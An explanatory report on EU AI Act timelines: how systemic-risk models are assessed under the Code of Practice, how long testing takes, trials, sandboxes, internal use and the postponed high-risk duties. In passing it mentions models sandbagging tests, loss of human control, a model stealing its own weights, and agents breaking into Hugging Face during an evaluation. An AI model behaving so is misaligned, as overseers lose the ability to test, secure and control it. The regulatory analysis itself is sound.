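### Identifying and testing the risks

The developer begins by listing the systemic risks that the model could pose. Four are compulsory:

- helping people to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or causing such accidents
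- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The developer must also consider other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, such as threats to critical infrastructure or democratic processes. For each risk it identifies, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. For cyberattacks, the US laboratory might describe a small criminal group that uses the model to break into a hospital's network and encrypt its records.

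The developer must then run evaluations that are at least state of the art. Testers must bring out as much of the model's ability as the attackers in the scenario could, for instance by giving it the same tools or fine-tuning it. They must also guard against the model recognising a test and deliberately underperforming. Where appropriate, the developer must give them a version with the fewest safeguards, because refusals can hide what the model could do once someone bypassed them. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to find dangers that nobody anticipated.

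The developer combines these results with outside information, such as records of past incidents, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a verbal rating such as "moderate" or a numerical range, according to the Future of Life Institute's text of the Code.

### Deciding whether to release

To judge the results, the developer sets risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability. At least one tier must be above anything the model has reached, so that the developer decides in advance what would count as more dangerous. Tiers are compulsory for the four listed risks, but for other risks the developer may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

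In an example with invented figures, the laboratory tests whether its model can break into a copy of a company network on its own. Tier 2 begins at a success rate of 10%, and tier 3 at 50%. Without its safeguards, the model succeeds in 18 of 50 attempts, or 36%, which puts it in tier 2. But the Code also requires a safety margin for weaknesses in the tests and for later improvements in capability. With only 50 attempts, the 95% confidence interval extends to 49%. The laboratory adds 10 percentage points because attackers may build better tools after the release, which brings the figure to 59%. It therefore treats the model as tier 3 and needs the stronger safeguards in its Framework.

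Under the Code, a developer that finds the risk unacceptable may not proceed with the model's development, use or release. It must hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards, and then identify and analyse the risks again and decide whether they are acceptable. The laboratory could filter requests for help with intrusions and offer the model's full cyber abilities only to vetted security firms. It would then have to show that the filter withstands determined attempts to get round it. This is harder for a model that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies.

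The same decision covers protection against theft. Developers must secure the model's parameters at least against insiders, including the model itself, and against outside criminal groups of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A model less capable than one already available for download is exempt, since a thief would gain little from it.

The Code also specifies who in the company should be responsible for managing risks. A company can comply, for example, by making the executives in charge of research or products responsible for the risks and having someone without such a role monitor how those executives manage them. A board committee supervises both, and an internal audit function or equivalent checks that the process works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds a legal interpretation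 and a checklist for dividing these roles, which it identifies as the part of this commitment that most needs clarification.

### The Model Report

The developer records all this in a Model Report, which it gives to the AI Office by the time it releases the model, with a short extension in some cases. The report must contain:

- a description of the model, how the developer built it, how it should behave, and the standing instructions it receives before each conversation
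- the reasons why the developer considers the risks acceptable, the safety margins, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- the evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards, and the limitations of those safeguards
- the reports of outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there were none
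- how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months

The random examples let the AI Office check the developer's interpretation of its test results. If the developer reports that the model failed to break into a network, a transcript might show that a software fault in the test caused the failure. The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires it. The public gets a summary at most, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

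The developer does not have to wait for a reply from the AI Office before it launches. If it later wants to give the model new tools that materially increase its abilities, it must repeat the risk assessment and update the report before customers get the change.

### Relief for models no riskier than an earlier one

The Code has a lighter procedure for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model can have been through the full process or have already been on the market when the Code appeared in July 2025, provided there is no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences. It must not create materially different risk scenarios, and the developer must know of no other change that would make it more dangerous.

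A developer compares the models one risk at a time, so a model can qualify for the risk of manipulation but not for cyberattacks. Where the model qualifies, the developer needs no outside evaluators but still has to submit a Model Report that justifies the comparison. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped.

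The relief suits a cheaper, smaller version of a model that the company already sells. It is little help with a new flagship, which a company launches because it scores higher than the last one. It also favours established developers, which know their own earlier models in detail. A newcomer can use a competitor's model as its reference only if it has enough information about that model, which it will not have for most closed models.

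### When outsiders must test the model

For any risk that does not qualify for this relief, both the developer's own staff and independent experts must test the model. The experts may not depend on the developer, financially or otherwise, and need experience both of evaluating models and of the risk in question. The developer must give them adequate access, time and computing power, and may not store or analyse their tests without permission. The experts keep control over the publication of their findings.

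A developer can proceed without an external evaluation if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and still failed to appoint one. It must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception matters because few organisations can do such evaluations. The European Commission has said that it will consider the field's immaturity when enforcing the rules.

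After release, the developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards, again unless the relief applies. The developer may not retaliate against them for what they publish if they follow certain rules, such as not misusing users' data.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Like the Act's rules on high-risk systems, the Code sets no fixed limit on risk. It doesn't specify a maximum probability of a cyberattack or rule out any capability. Each developer defines its own risk tiers and decides what follows from each. If a competitor of the US laboratory started tier 3 at 80% successful intrusions, it could release an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, and both companies would have followed the Code's steps. Developers have a commercial reason to choose looser limits, since a developer that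 holds a model back loses customers to one that does not. Even the Code's definition of best practice depends on what providers of such models accept.

The Code's recitals describe finding the most effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge", which is one reason not to set numbers that might soon be wrong. The Code instead regulates how a developer makes the release decision. The developer must consider all four compulsory risks and use methods that go beyond current best practice, unless a simpler one conclusively rules out the risk. It must also explain to the AI Office why its limits keep the risk acceptable, though its own outside evaluators may contradict it.

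These rules make lax limits hard to hide but do not forbid them. They should work best while only a few companies train such models, because the AI Office can compare their tiers and ask why one company's third tier starts at 80% and another's at 50%. If hundreds of models pass the 10^25 threshold, comparing them will be much harder. Since following the Code does not prove compliance with the Act, a developer that kept to its own limits could still breach Article 55 if they were too loose, and it might learn this only after the launch.

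## When must testing start, and how long does it take?

The Act sets no minimum testing period. Providers of high-risk systems may test them at any time during development, as long as they complete the required tests before release. Developers of systemic-risk models must meet several fixed deadlines, but most are for writing documents or sending them to the Commission. These developers largely decide how long to spend looking for dangerous capabilities, though they may have to defend that decision to the AI Office.

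### From planning a model to releasing it

The earliest deadline can fall before training begins. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 training operations. It can usually foresee this because it has to reserve computing power for such a large training run in advance, according to the Commission's guidelines, as reported by the news site PPC Land.

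A company that has signed the Code of Practice must then confirm its Safety and Security Framework, which means getting the approvals its own rules require. It must do so within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The two-week limit matters only if the company notifies the Commission less than six weeks before release. The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirmation. The Framework includes an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far, which gives the AI Office some warning of more dangerous models.

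Testing starts during training. The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, according to PPC Land, and the Code requires signatories to assess risks throughout the lifecycle. Before the full assessment, signatories can use lighter tests, such as automated ones, at "trigger points" that they choose and justify in the Framework. A trigger point can be an amount of computing, a stage of development or a decision to give more people access. The US laboratory in the earlier examples might run automated hacking tests a quarter of the way through the planned training, at the halfway point, and again before its staff can use the model. If the model did unexpectedly well, the laboratory might have to test it more thoroughly or bring the full assessment forward.

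The Code does not specify how many trigger points are enough. The Commission had promised to clarify how the duties apply before release, but the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) found no significant explanation in the guidelines.

The full assessment must be complete before release. The Code says that evaluators need enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods, but does not set this as a minimum. A team could argue for less time if it is repeating a well-tried automated test, and may need more if it has to invent a test for a new biological risk. The same guidance applies to outside evaluators.

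Some of the 20 days can come before training ends, because the Code lets developers reuse earlier results that are still appropriate. The laboratory could test a nearly finished version while its engineers continue to improve it. But if a late change made the model more capable, some of the results might no longer apply.

The developer must give the AI Office its Model Report by the day of release. It may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must already explain why the risks are acceptable and describe any model features that materially change the wider risk landscape. The extension therefore gives the developer more time to write up its tests but not to run them.

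According to the Future of Life Institute's text of the Code, the developer must update the report after release at least every six months for its most capable models, and before any deliberate change that materially alters what a model can do. The developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will be released within a month, or if the model is no riskier than an approved earlier one. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance with the Act.

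### An example: a release on 1 March 2027

Suppose the US laboratory has just signed the Code and plans to release its first systemic-risk model in the EU on Monday 1 March 2027. On 7 September 2026 it reserves the chips and calculates that training the model will take more than 10^25 operations. The dates below ignore public holidays.

| Date | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September 2026 | Last day to notify the Commission | The Act |
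| 19 October 2026 | Last day to confirm the Framework, if the laboratory notified on 21 September | Fixed by the Code |
| 4 January 2027 | Public call for outside evaluators opens, if it lasts 20 business days | Example in the Code |
| 1 February 2027 | Final tests start, if they last 20 business days | Example in the Code |
| 1 March 2027 | Release in the EU, with the Model Report due | Fixed by the Code |
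| 22 March 2027 | Last day for the full Model Report, if the laboratory qualifies for the 15-day extension | Fixed by the Code |
| 1 September 2027 | Updated report due, if the first arrived on 1 March and no exception applies | Fixed by the Code |

The laboratory must notify the Commission 23 weeks before release, but neither the Act nor the Code prevents it from starting its final tests on 15 February and arguing that ten business days are enough. Its position would be weaker if the AI Office later found that the tests had missed something.

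A bad result is harder to plan for. Suppose the tests show on 26 February that the model is too good at breaking into networks. The laboratory spends the following week building a filter, then starts another 20 business days of testing on 8 March. The earliest release date is now 5 April, five weeks later than planned. The delay might be shorter if the laboratory only had to repeat the tests that the filter affects, and it would be longer if the filter failed.

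The testing period in the Code's example delays a launch only if the developer would otherwise have tested for less time. A company that already spends six weeks on similar tests would face little delay if those tests meet the Code's standards. A company that normally spends one week could face a delay of three weeks. It could still release the model in the United States on 8 February and in Europe three weeks later, after finishing the remaining tests, because the Code's release deadlines depend on when the model is first supplied in the EU.

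### How long companies test in practice

Twenty business days, or about four weeks, is longer than some recent tests and much shorter than some older ones. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that the company had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. One of them told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities had emerged only two months into testing. On that account, a four-week test would have ended too early to find them. OpenAI attributed the shorter periods to greater efficiency, including automated tests.

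The report relied largely on unnamed sources and appeared before the Code was finished, so it does not show how OpenAI tests now. The number of days is also an imperfect measure of thoroughness, since an automated test can make thousands of attempts overnight. Automation helps less when testers don't yet know what they are looking for, which is one reason the Code also requires open-ended testing.

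Another rough comparison is how long companies use models internally before release. The legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites OpenAI's documentation to show that GPT-4 was available inside the company for six months before its release. It also cites METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, which reported that in February and March 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

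Two months is about twice the 20 business days in the Code's example, so an average developer should have time for that much testing without delaying its launch. But the two months measure how far internal models are ahead of public ones, and companies do not necessarily spend that time on safety tests. Employees may be using the model for ordinary work, and training may still be under way. Anthropic, for example, gave its staff several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during the late stages of training. Internal use may therefore reveal problems in a version that differs from the one customers get.

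In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, urged the industry to slow down enough to make each model safe and let outside evaluators confirm that it is safe. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, replied that much of this had been EU law since August 2025 and that the AI Omnibus had left it unchanged. This is a fair description of the duties to test models and report incidents, but EU law is less demanding on timing than Amodei's proposal implies, because a developer that tests quickly and can justify its methods may release a model as soon as it finishes testing.

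### Trials of high-risk systems with real users

Article 60 of the Act allows an optional trial of high-risk systems before release. The Dutch firm can test its CV-screening tool on old applications, but this will not show whether recruiters ignore the tool's warnings or accept every ranking it suggests. In a trial, the firm can try the tool with a real employer and real applicants. The trial does not count as placing the tool on the market or putting it into service, so the firm can run it before completing the conformity assessment.

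The firm must first send a testing plan to the market surveillance authority of the country where the trial will take place. The plan describes the trial's aims, methods, location, participants and duration. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the firm may treat the plan as approved, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 60*, which reproduces the amended text. In countries whose national law does not recognise approval by silence, the firm must wait for explicit authorisation, however long it takes.

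The firm must also register the trial and either be established in the EU or have a legal representative there. It may send the data outside the EU only with appropriate safeguards. Applicants must normally give informed consent, and the firm must be able to reverse or disregard the tool's decisions.

A trial may last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The firm can extend it by up to another six months if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. If the firm submitted its plan on 3 January 2028 and heard nothing, it could start on 3 February and continue until early August. With the extension, it could continue until early February 2029, 13 months after submitting the plan. The firm could also stop sooner or not hold a trial at all.

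A trial may still save time overall. If it shows that recruiters misread the scores, the firm can redesign the screen before it completes the conformity assessment and signs the declaration. If the firm discovers the problem after launch, it may have to correct a product that customers already use, and a substantial modification would require a new assessment.

Article 60 originally covered only stand-alone high-risk systems. The AI Omnibus extended it to products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts, although other EU and national rules on testing these products still apply. For medical devices, certification time may affect the launch date more than the length of a trial. The Omnibus also added Article 60a, which allows member states to permit similar trials for products under Section B, such as cars and machinery, but does not require them to. A robot maker might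 therefore be able to run a trial in one country but not in a neighbouring one.

### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a company develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision for a limited time before release. The company and the authority agree on a plan, and the authority advises on how to meet the Act's requirements. Participation is voluntary. The programme can include a trial in real conditions, but a company may use it mainly to get legal questions answered.

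The sandbox could shorten the later stages of a launch. At the end, the authority writes a report on what the company did and learned. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take this report positively into account to speed up the conformity assessment to a reasonable extent, but it does not replace the assessment. For the Dutch firm, which assesses itself, the main benefit would be advice on matters such as its 5-point fairness threshold, which no official would otherwise review before launch.

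Each member state must have access to at least one working sandbox by 2 August 2027. The law firm Cooley notes that the original deadline was 2 August 2026, the same day the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start. A country could therefore have opened its sandbox on the day companies had to comply. The AI Omnibus postponed the sandboxes by 12 months and these duties by 16, which leaves four months between them. If a sandbox opens on the deadline, a company that joins that day and needs six months there will still be in it when the duties start on 2 December 2027. Makers of high-risk products such as medical devices have a full year between the sandbox deadline and the start of their duties.

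The Omnibus also created an EU-level sandbox, which the AI Office will run, giving priority to smaller companies. Member states have until August 2027 to open their own sandboxes, so there is little experience yet to show whether sandboxes bring products to market faster.

### Does the Act apply to a model used only inside the company?

A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or may never release it. If the Act's duties apply to internal use, they could slow a company's research as well as its sales. Pistillo considers it an open question whether they apply, because the Act, unlike California's SB 53, does not expressly mention the risks of internal use.

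For a model that the company intends to release in the EU, the Code already covers part of this period. Signatories must judge the model's risks acceptable before they continue developing it, and must report serious incidents throughout its lifecycle. For example, they must normally report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that the model was involved. Such incidents can happen before a launch, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026.

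The dispute is mainly about models that have not been released in the EU. The Commission counts such a model as placed on the market only if its use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. It bases this position on Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction.

Pistillo sets out a broader reading based on AI systems. Suppose the US laboratory builds its unreleased model into a coding assistant and gives the assistant to engineers in its Paris office. The laboratory has then arguably put an AI system into service, since the term covers a provider's own use. Under Recital 97, if a company builds its own model into such a system, the model counts as placed on the market. The duties for general-purpose models would therefore begin when the Paris engineers received the assistant. Companies rarely use a model without building it into some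 kind of system, so this reading would cover most internal use in the EU.

The Act might apply even if only staff in California operated the assistant, because its rule on output used in the EU could cover research results that the laboratory sends to Paris. Pistillo also argues that excluding internal general-purpose models would be odd, because the Act would then apply to a narrow internal tool, such as one that ranks job applicants, but not to a far more capable model that could help build its own successor.

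The Act's wording supports arguments against this reading. The Act applies to general-purpose models once a company places them on the market, and mentions "putting into service" only for AI systems. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

Recital 97 also poses a difficulty for Pistillo's main argument about models. The argument depends on one sentence of the recital, but another sentence says that the duties should "in any case" not apply to purely internal processes that meet neither of the Commission's conditions. A court that relied on the first sentence would have to explain why it did not apply the second. Much would then depend on whether the internal use was "essential" to the product. The laboratory would struggle to deny this if the assistant wrote most of the code for its commercial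 chatbot, but could easily do so if staff used the assistant only to summarise meetings.

The Act also has two exemptions for research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo takes this to cover the work of building a model, but not its later use by staff. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. A laboratory might claim that this second exemption covers a model that helps design better models.

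Pistillo thinks the second exemption is narrower, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. To separate the two, he borrows from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, which treats research as scientific if it is done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a chemical a year. By analogy, the exemption could cover a small model that researchers deliberately train to deceive, to find out whether safety training removes the deception. It would not cover a model that improves a company's training methods or makes its chips run more efficiently.

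Pistillo acknowledges that the comparison has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is plainly scientific despite its size, and the GDPR does not define scientific research by scale. The purpose of the work can also be unclear, since a company may use a discovery from basic research in its next commercial model.

Applied to the US laboratory, the Commission's test and the broader reading would probably give these results:

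| Internal use of a general-purpose model | Commission's test | Broader reading |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers in California use it to build the next model, and no output reaches the EU | Not covered | Not covered |
| Engineers in Paris use it to write code for a commercial chatbot | Covered if the use is essential to the chatbot | Covered |
| Staff in Dublin use it to decide appeals from European customers who have lost their accounts | Covered | Covered |
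| Researchers in Paris build a small model solely to study deception | Not covered | Not covered |

The Commission's test is the safer guide for now, although the Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently. Even where the duties do not apply, the AI Office may learn about internal use later through the Model Report. When a signatory releases a systemic-risk model, this report must describe how the company has used the model so far, including to develop other models. If the company never releases the model, no report is due unless the internal use itself counts as placing the model on the market.

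The broader reading would also give foreign companies a reason to keep unreleased models out of their European offices. A US laboratory could go on using a model in California while its engineers in Paris waited for the assessment, just as European customers might wait for a launch.

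## Why were the high-risk duties postponed, and what does that do to launch dates?

The duties for high-risk systems have not started. Under the original Act, makers of stand-alone systems would have had to comply from August 2026, but most of the technical standards meant to show them how were unfinished, and some member states had not set up their authorities. The AI Omnibus postponed the deadline by 16 months for these companies and by 12 months for makers of systems embedded in products. A company that launches before the new dates can avoid the duties as long as it makes no major changes to the product's design.

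### The calendar

Cooley compared the old and new timetables. Most of the dates outside the high-risk rules stayed the same.

| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the original eight practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
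| Enforcement of those duties by the AI Office | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot or seeing a deepfake | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
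| Duties for product-embedded high-risk systems | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Act did not yet require hiring tools to be assessed in late 2026, so a tool that reached Europe then was not delayed by a mandatory assessment, although its maker may have been preparing for one.

A product's launch date already affects when it must carry machine-readable marks. An image generator released on 1 August 2026 had four months to add them, while one released a day later needed them immediately. The four months were a compromise. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission and the Council had wanted six months and the European Parliament three.

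### How the delay came about

In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. The Act was not published until July 2024, so the drafters spent their first year working on a law whose text could still change, and they missed the deadline. In 2025 the Commission renewed its request and set a later deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026) gives the new deadline as August 2025, while slides published by the Council of the EU give it as August 2026. The drafters had finished none of the standards by August 2025 and one by August 2026.

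In July 2025, the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, signed an open letter asking the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on the duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission refused, and the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule a month later.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up their work on the standards. National members normally comment on a draft in a public enquiry and later hold a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure in which a draft that does well in the enquiry skips the vote, and the drafters deal with the comments in the next version. The law firm CMS reported that several members of the technical committee feared this would undermine consensus.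 Companies could also run into trouble if they build their procedures on a first version that the committee is already revising.

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The law firm A&O Shearman expected a political agreement by 28 April 2026, but the negotiators didn't reach one until 7 May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have started. Until the final votes, a cautious company had to keep preparing for August 2026 in case the Omnibus failed or came too late.

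It is hard to say how much the lobbying contributed, because the companies were asking for more time just as the standards were running late. The outcome matches the availability of standards more closely than the request in the companies' letter. Legislators postponed the high-risk duties, which lacked standards, but not the general-purpose duties, for which the Code of Practice was ready.

The European Union's legislators, in the recitals of the Omnibus, also blame member states for being slow to set up their authorities and the arrangements for outside assessment. Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, considers this the more substantial cause. The Act can legally apply without standards, since they are voluntary and a provider can show compliance in other ways, but it legally requires enforcement structures in the member states. The member states' delay explains why the Act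 could not work properly on time, but the missing standards probably mattered more to a company deciding what to test.

### Why the start dates no longer depend on the standards

The Commission originally proposed to start the high-risk duties after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, rather than on a fixed date. The duties for stand-alone systems would have started six months after that decision, and those for product-embedded systems 12 months after it. The proposal also capped the delay. Lewis Silkin (2025) put the maximum at 16 months, which meant 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems.

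Linking the start date to the standards would have spared companies from having to comply before the standards were ready. But it would also have made the date depend on a Commission decision, and indirectly on drafters who had already missed their deadlines. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that the standards were ready, the duties would have started on 1 September. The Dutch firm, planning to launch its CV-screening tool in October, would have learned only in March that it needed a conformity assessment before launching.

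Some member states wanted more predictability. In comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), Ireland called fixed extensions essential for legal certainty. The Council and Parliament rejected the conditional mechanism, and for stand-alone systems they chose the latest date that the Commission's proposal would have allowed. This gave companies a firm date, but also a risk that the duties for these systems will start on 2 December 2027 while important standards are still missing. Under the Omnibus, the Commission should have supporting measures in place "in due time", but the start date does not depend on those measures.

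### Which standards are ready?

One standard, EN 18286, is complete. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. According to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. Under the original timetable, the duties for stand-alone systems would have started ten weeks before the citation.

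The Dutch firm can use EN 18286 to decide who approves a test, how to record the result and what to do when a customer reports a fault. The standard covers the company's management, so the firm still needs other guidance on whether a 5-point gap between men and women is acceptable. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates the standard's effect when it says that it "changes everything".

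The standards that might help with that question are still drafts. The one on risk management, prEN 18228, went to public enquiry in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). According to CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for *prEN 18282*, the cybersecurity draft was due to go to enquiry on 27 August 2025 but went on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late. The entry lists publication for 12 January 2027.

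The European Commission checks whether a published standard accurately reflects the Act before citing it. It cited EN 18286 about three months after the standard's adoption. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would gain legal effect in mid-April 2027, leaving the Dutch firm seven and a half months to apply it. Another eight-month delay would mean the citation came after the duties began.

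Pressure for speed also conflicts with demands for openness. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, whose office investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, called for more transparency in how the standards organisations work (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Wider scrutiny could catch weaknesses in the drafts, but dealing with more objections would take time.

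For general-purpose models, the Commission had not even requested harmonised standards by October 2026. It points providers to the Code of Practice instead.

### Guidelines and notified bodies

The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also late. The Act required them by 2 February 2026, according to the datalawgy newsletter's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May and planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded. The draft contains practical examples but is not binding. A company that relies on it to treat its product as exempt may have to reconsider when the final text appears.

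Other guidance will arrive close to the start of the duties even if the Commission meets its deadline. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the plan providers need to monitor a product after release. A firm that waited for the template would have three months to write its plan before the duties for stand-alone systems begin.

Some companies also need a notified body to assess their products. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo writes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that few bodies can assess products under the AI Act and other EU laws together. The Omnibus is meant to increase their number. Bodies already approved to check medical devices can temporarily assess the AI in those devices under that approval. Their deadline to apply for designation under the AI Act is about six months before the duties for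 such products start. If the law covering the product allows it, a body can file a single application for both laws.

Makers of stand-alone biometric systems get no such temporary arrangement, although their duties start eight months earlier. They need a certification body designated under the AI Act itself for their type of system. The Omnibus has separate codes for remote identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, and further codes for the underlying technology, such as generative AI, so a body approved for face recognition may be unable to certify an emotion recognition product. If a company cannot assess its own system because the standards are missing, it could have a finished product and nobody available to certify it.

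### The exemption for products already on the market

Article 111 of the Act, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces as amended, exempts a system from the high-risk duties if it was on the market before they start, unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers everyone who handles the system, including an employer that uses it. The bans on practices such as social scoring still apply.

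The AI Omnibus clarified that selling a single unit before the deadline is enough to cover later units of the same type and model. For example, a manufacturer that lawfully sells one AI-equipped hospital scanner in July 2028 can keep making and selling that model after 2 August 2028 without new certification under the Act, as long as the design stays the same.

Systems intended for public authorities have a limited exemption. Their providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030, regardless of when the system came onto the market. AI components of the EU's large databases for purposes such as border control have until 31 December 2030 to comply, if they were on the market before 2 August 2027.

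General-purpose models released before August 2025 get extra time, but they must comply by 2 August 2027 even if their providers never change them. If a model has few remaining customers, withdrawing it may be cheaper than documenting it.

### One hiring tool, three cases

Suppose the Dutch firm supplies its CV-screening tool to a first customer on 15 November 2027. The high-risk duties start 17 days later but do not apply to this tool, so the firm needs no conformity assessment, CE marking or registration. It can sign up new private customers in 2028 and 2029 with the same version. Announcing the tool or opening a waiting list before the deadline would not count as supplying it. If the firm also designs the tool for city councils, it has to comply by August 2030.

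If the firm instead plans to launch the same tool nine weeks later, on 17 January 2028, it must complete all the high-risk duties first. If that work takes until April, the launch moves to April. A rival that released an almost identical tool in November can sell it throughout this period without having done any of that work.

In the third case, the firm launches in November 2027 and redesigns the tool in June 2028 so that it also scores video interviews. This is very probably a significant change, so the firm must bring the whole tool into compliance, including the unaltered parts, before releasing the new version. It can probably keep selling the old version in the meantime, because that design was on the market before the deadline.

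Smaller changes are harder to judge. Recital 177 of the Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But the firm in the third case never made a first assessment, so it has no pre-planned changes to rely on when it retrains the tool or replaces the language model inside it. The Omnibus adds to the uncertainty because one sentence in its recitals protects a system as long as its design "remains unchanged", while another refers only to a "significant" change. Correcting a menu should be safe under either wording, but replacing the language model might not be.

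### Do companies have a reason to launch early?

Under these rules, a company benefits from launching shortly before the deadline. If the Dutch firm finishes programming on 1 October 2027 and needs four more months for the compliance work, it can launch immediately or do that work first and launch on 1 February 2028. Launching immediately gives it four extra months of sales and an exemption that has no fixed end date if its customers are private. It could then do the compliance work in time for its next version.

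After the deadline, the firm has less incentive to improve its product. A redesign that takes two months to program might need another four months of compliance work, so the firm could postpone it or combine several improvements in one large release. In the worst case, it would leave a known fault in place. If the tool penalised career breaks, for example, retraining it might make it fairer but could also end the exemption. European customers might then get the first version of a product earlier than they otherwise would, but wait longer for the second.

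Several things weaken this incentive. Hiring software built on a language model becomes outdated quickly, and the firm may have to replace the model when its supplier withdraws it. A lift or a scanner can stay on sale unchanged for much longer. Large employers may also prefer a tool with a CE marking, especially if they fear discrimination claims. Companies that hope to sell to public authorities will need to comply by 2030 anyway.

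There is little evidence that companies act on the incentive. Cooley and Cuatrecasas both explain the exemption in detail, but neither names a company that has brought forward a launch or put off a redesign because of it. Cooley advises companies to prepare early for the duties. A rush to launch stand-alone systems would probably appear only in the second half of 2027, and would be hard to measure because exempt tools do not have to be listed in the EU database. The clearest sign would be a cluster of launches in November 2027, followed by very few in early 2028.

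### Was the delay justified?

Industry argues that companies cannot comply with requirements such as "appropriate" accuracy before anyone has translated them into technical terms. Companies that try may spend heavily on tests and documents that do not satisfy the eventual standard. The timetable partly supports this argument, since no standard would have had legal effect on 2 August 2026.

Some companies can comply without standards, however. The Dutch firm may assess its own tool and justify its own methods, so it could legally have launched in August 2026, though with more uncertainty. The lack of standards is a bigger obstacle for makers of biometric systems and of some products such as lifts. They may need an outside check by a notified body when they have no standards to follow, and those bodies might not have been available.

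One argument against the delay is that it leaves the people whom the duties protect with fewer safeguards. A job applicant rejected by a biased tool in 2027 can still rely on the GDPR and discrimination law, but the AI Act will not have required the maker to test the tool for bias before selling it. Because of the exemption, the same could be true in 2029. The news site Verdict criticised the proposed delay for risking "privileging market speed over rights" and for inviting uneven enforcement across member states. The campaign group The Good Lobby (2026) argues that the Omnibus, meant to simplify the rules, may have complicated them further.

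The delay is also unfair to companies that prepared for the original date. A firm that finished its compliance work for August 2026 has paid for tests and documents that its competitors can postpone for 16 months, or avoid for longer by launching before December 2027. The firm keeps some advantage because it can redesign its product later with less extra work, but it has less reason to prepare early for the next EU deadline.

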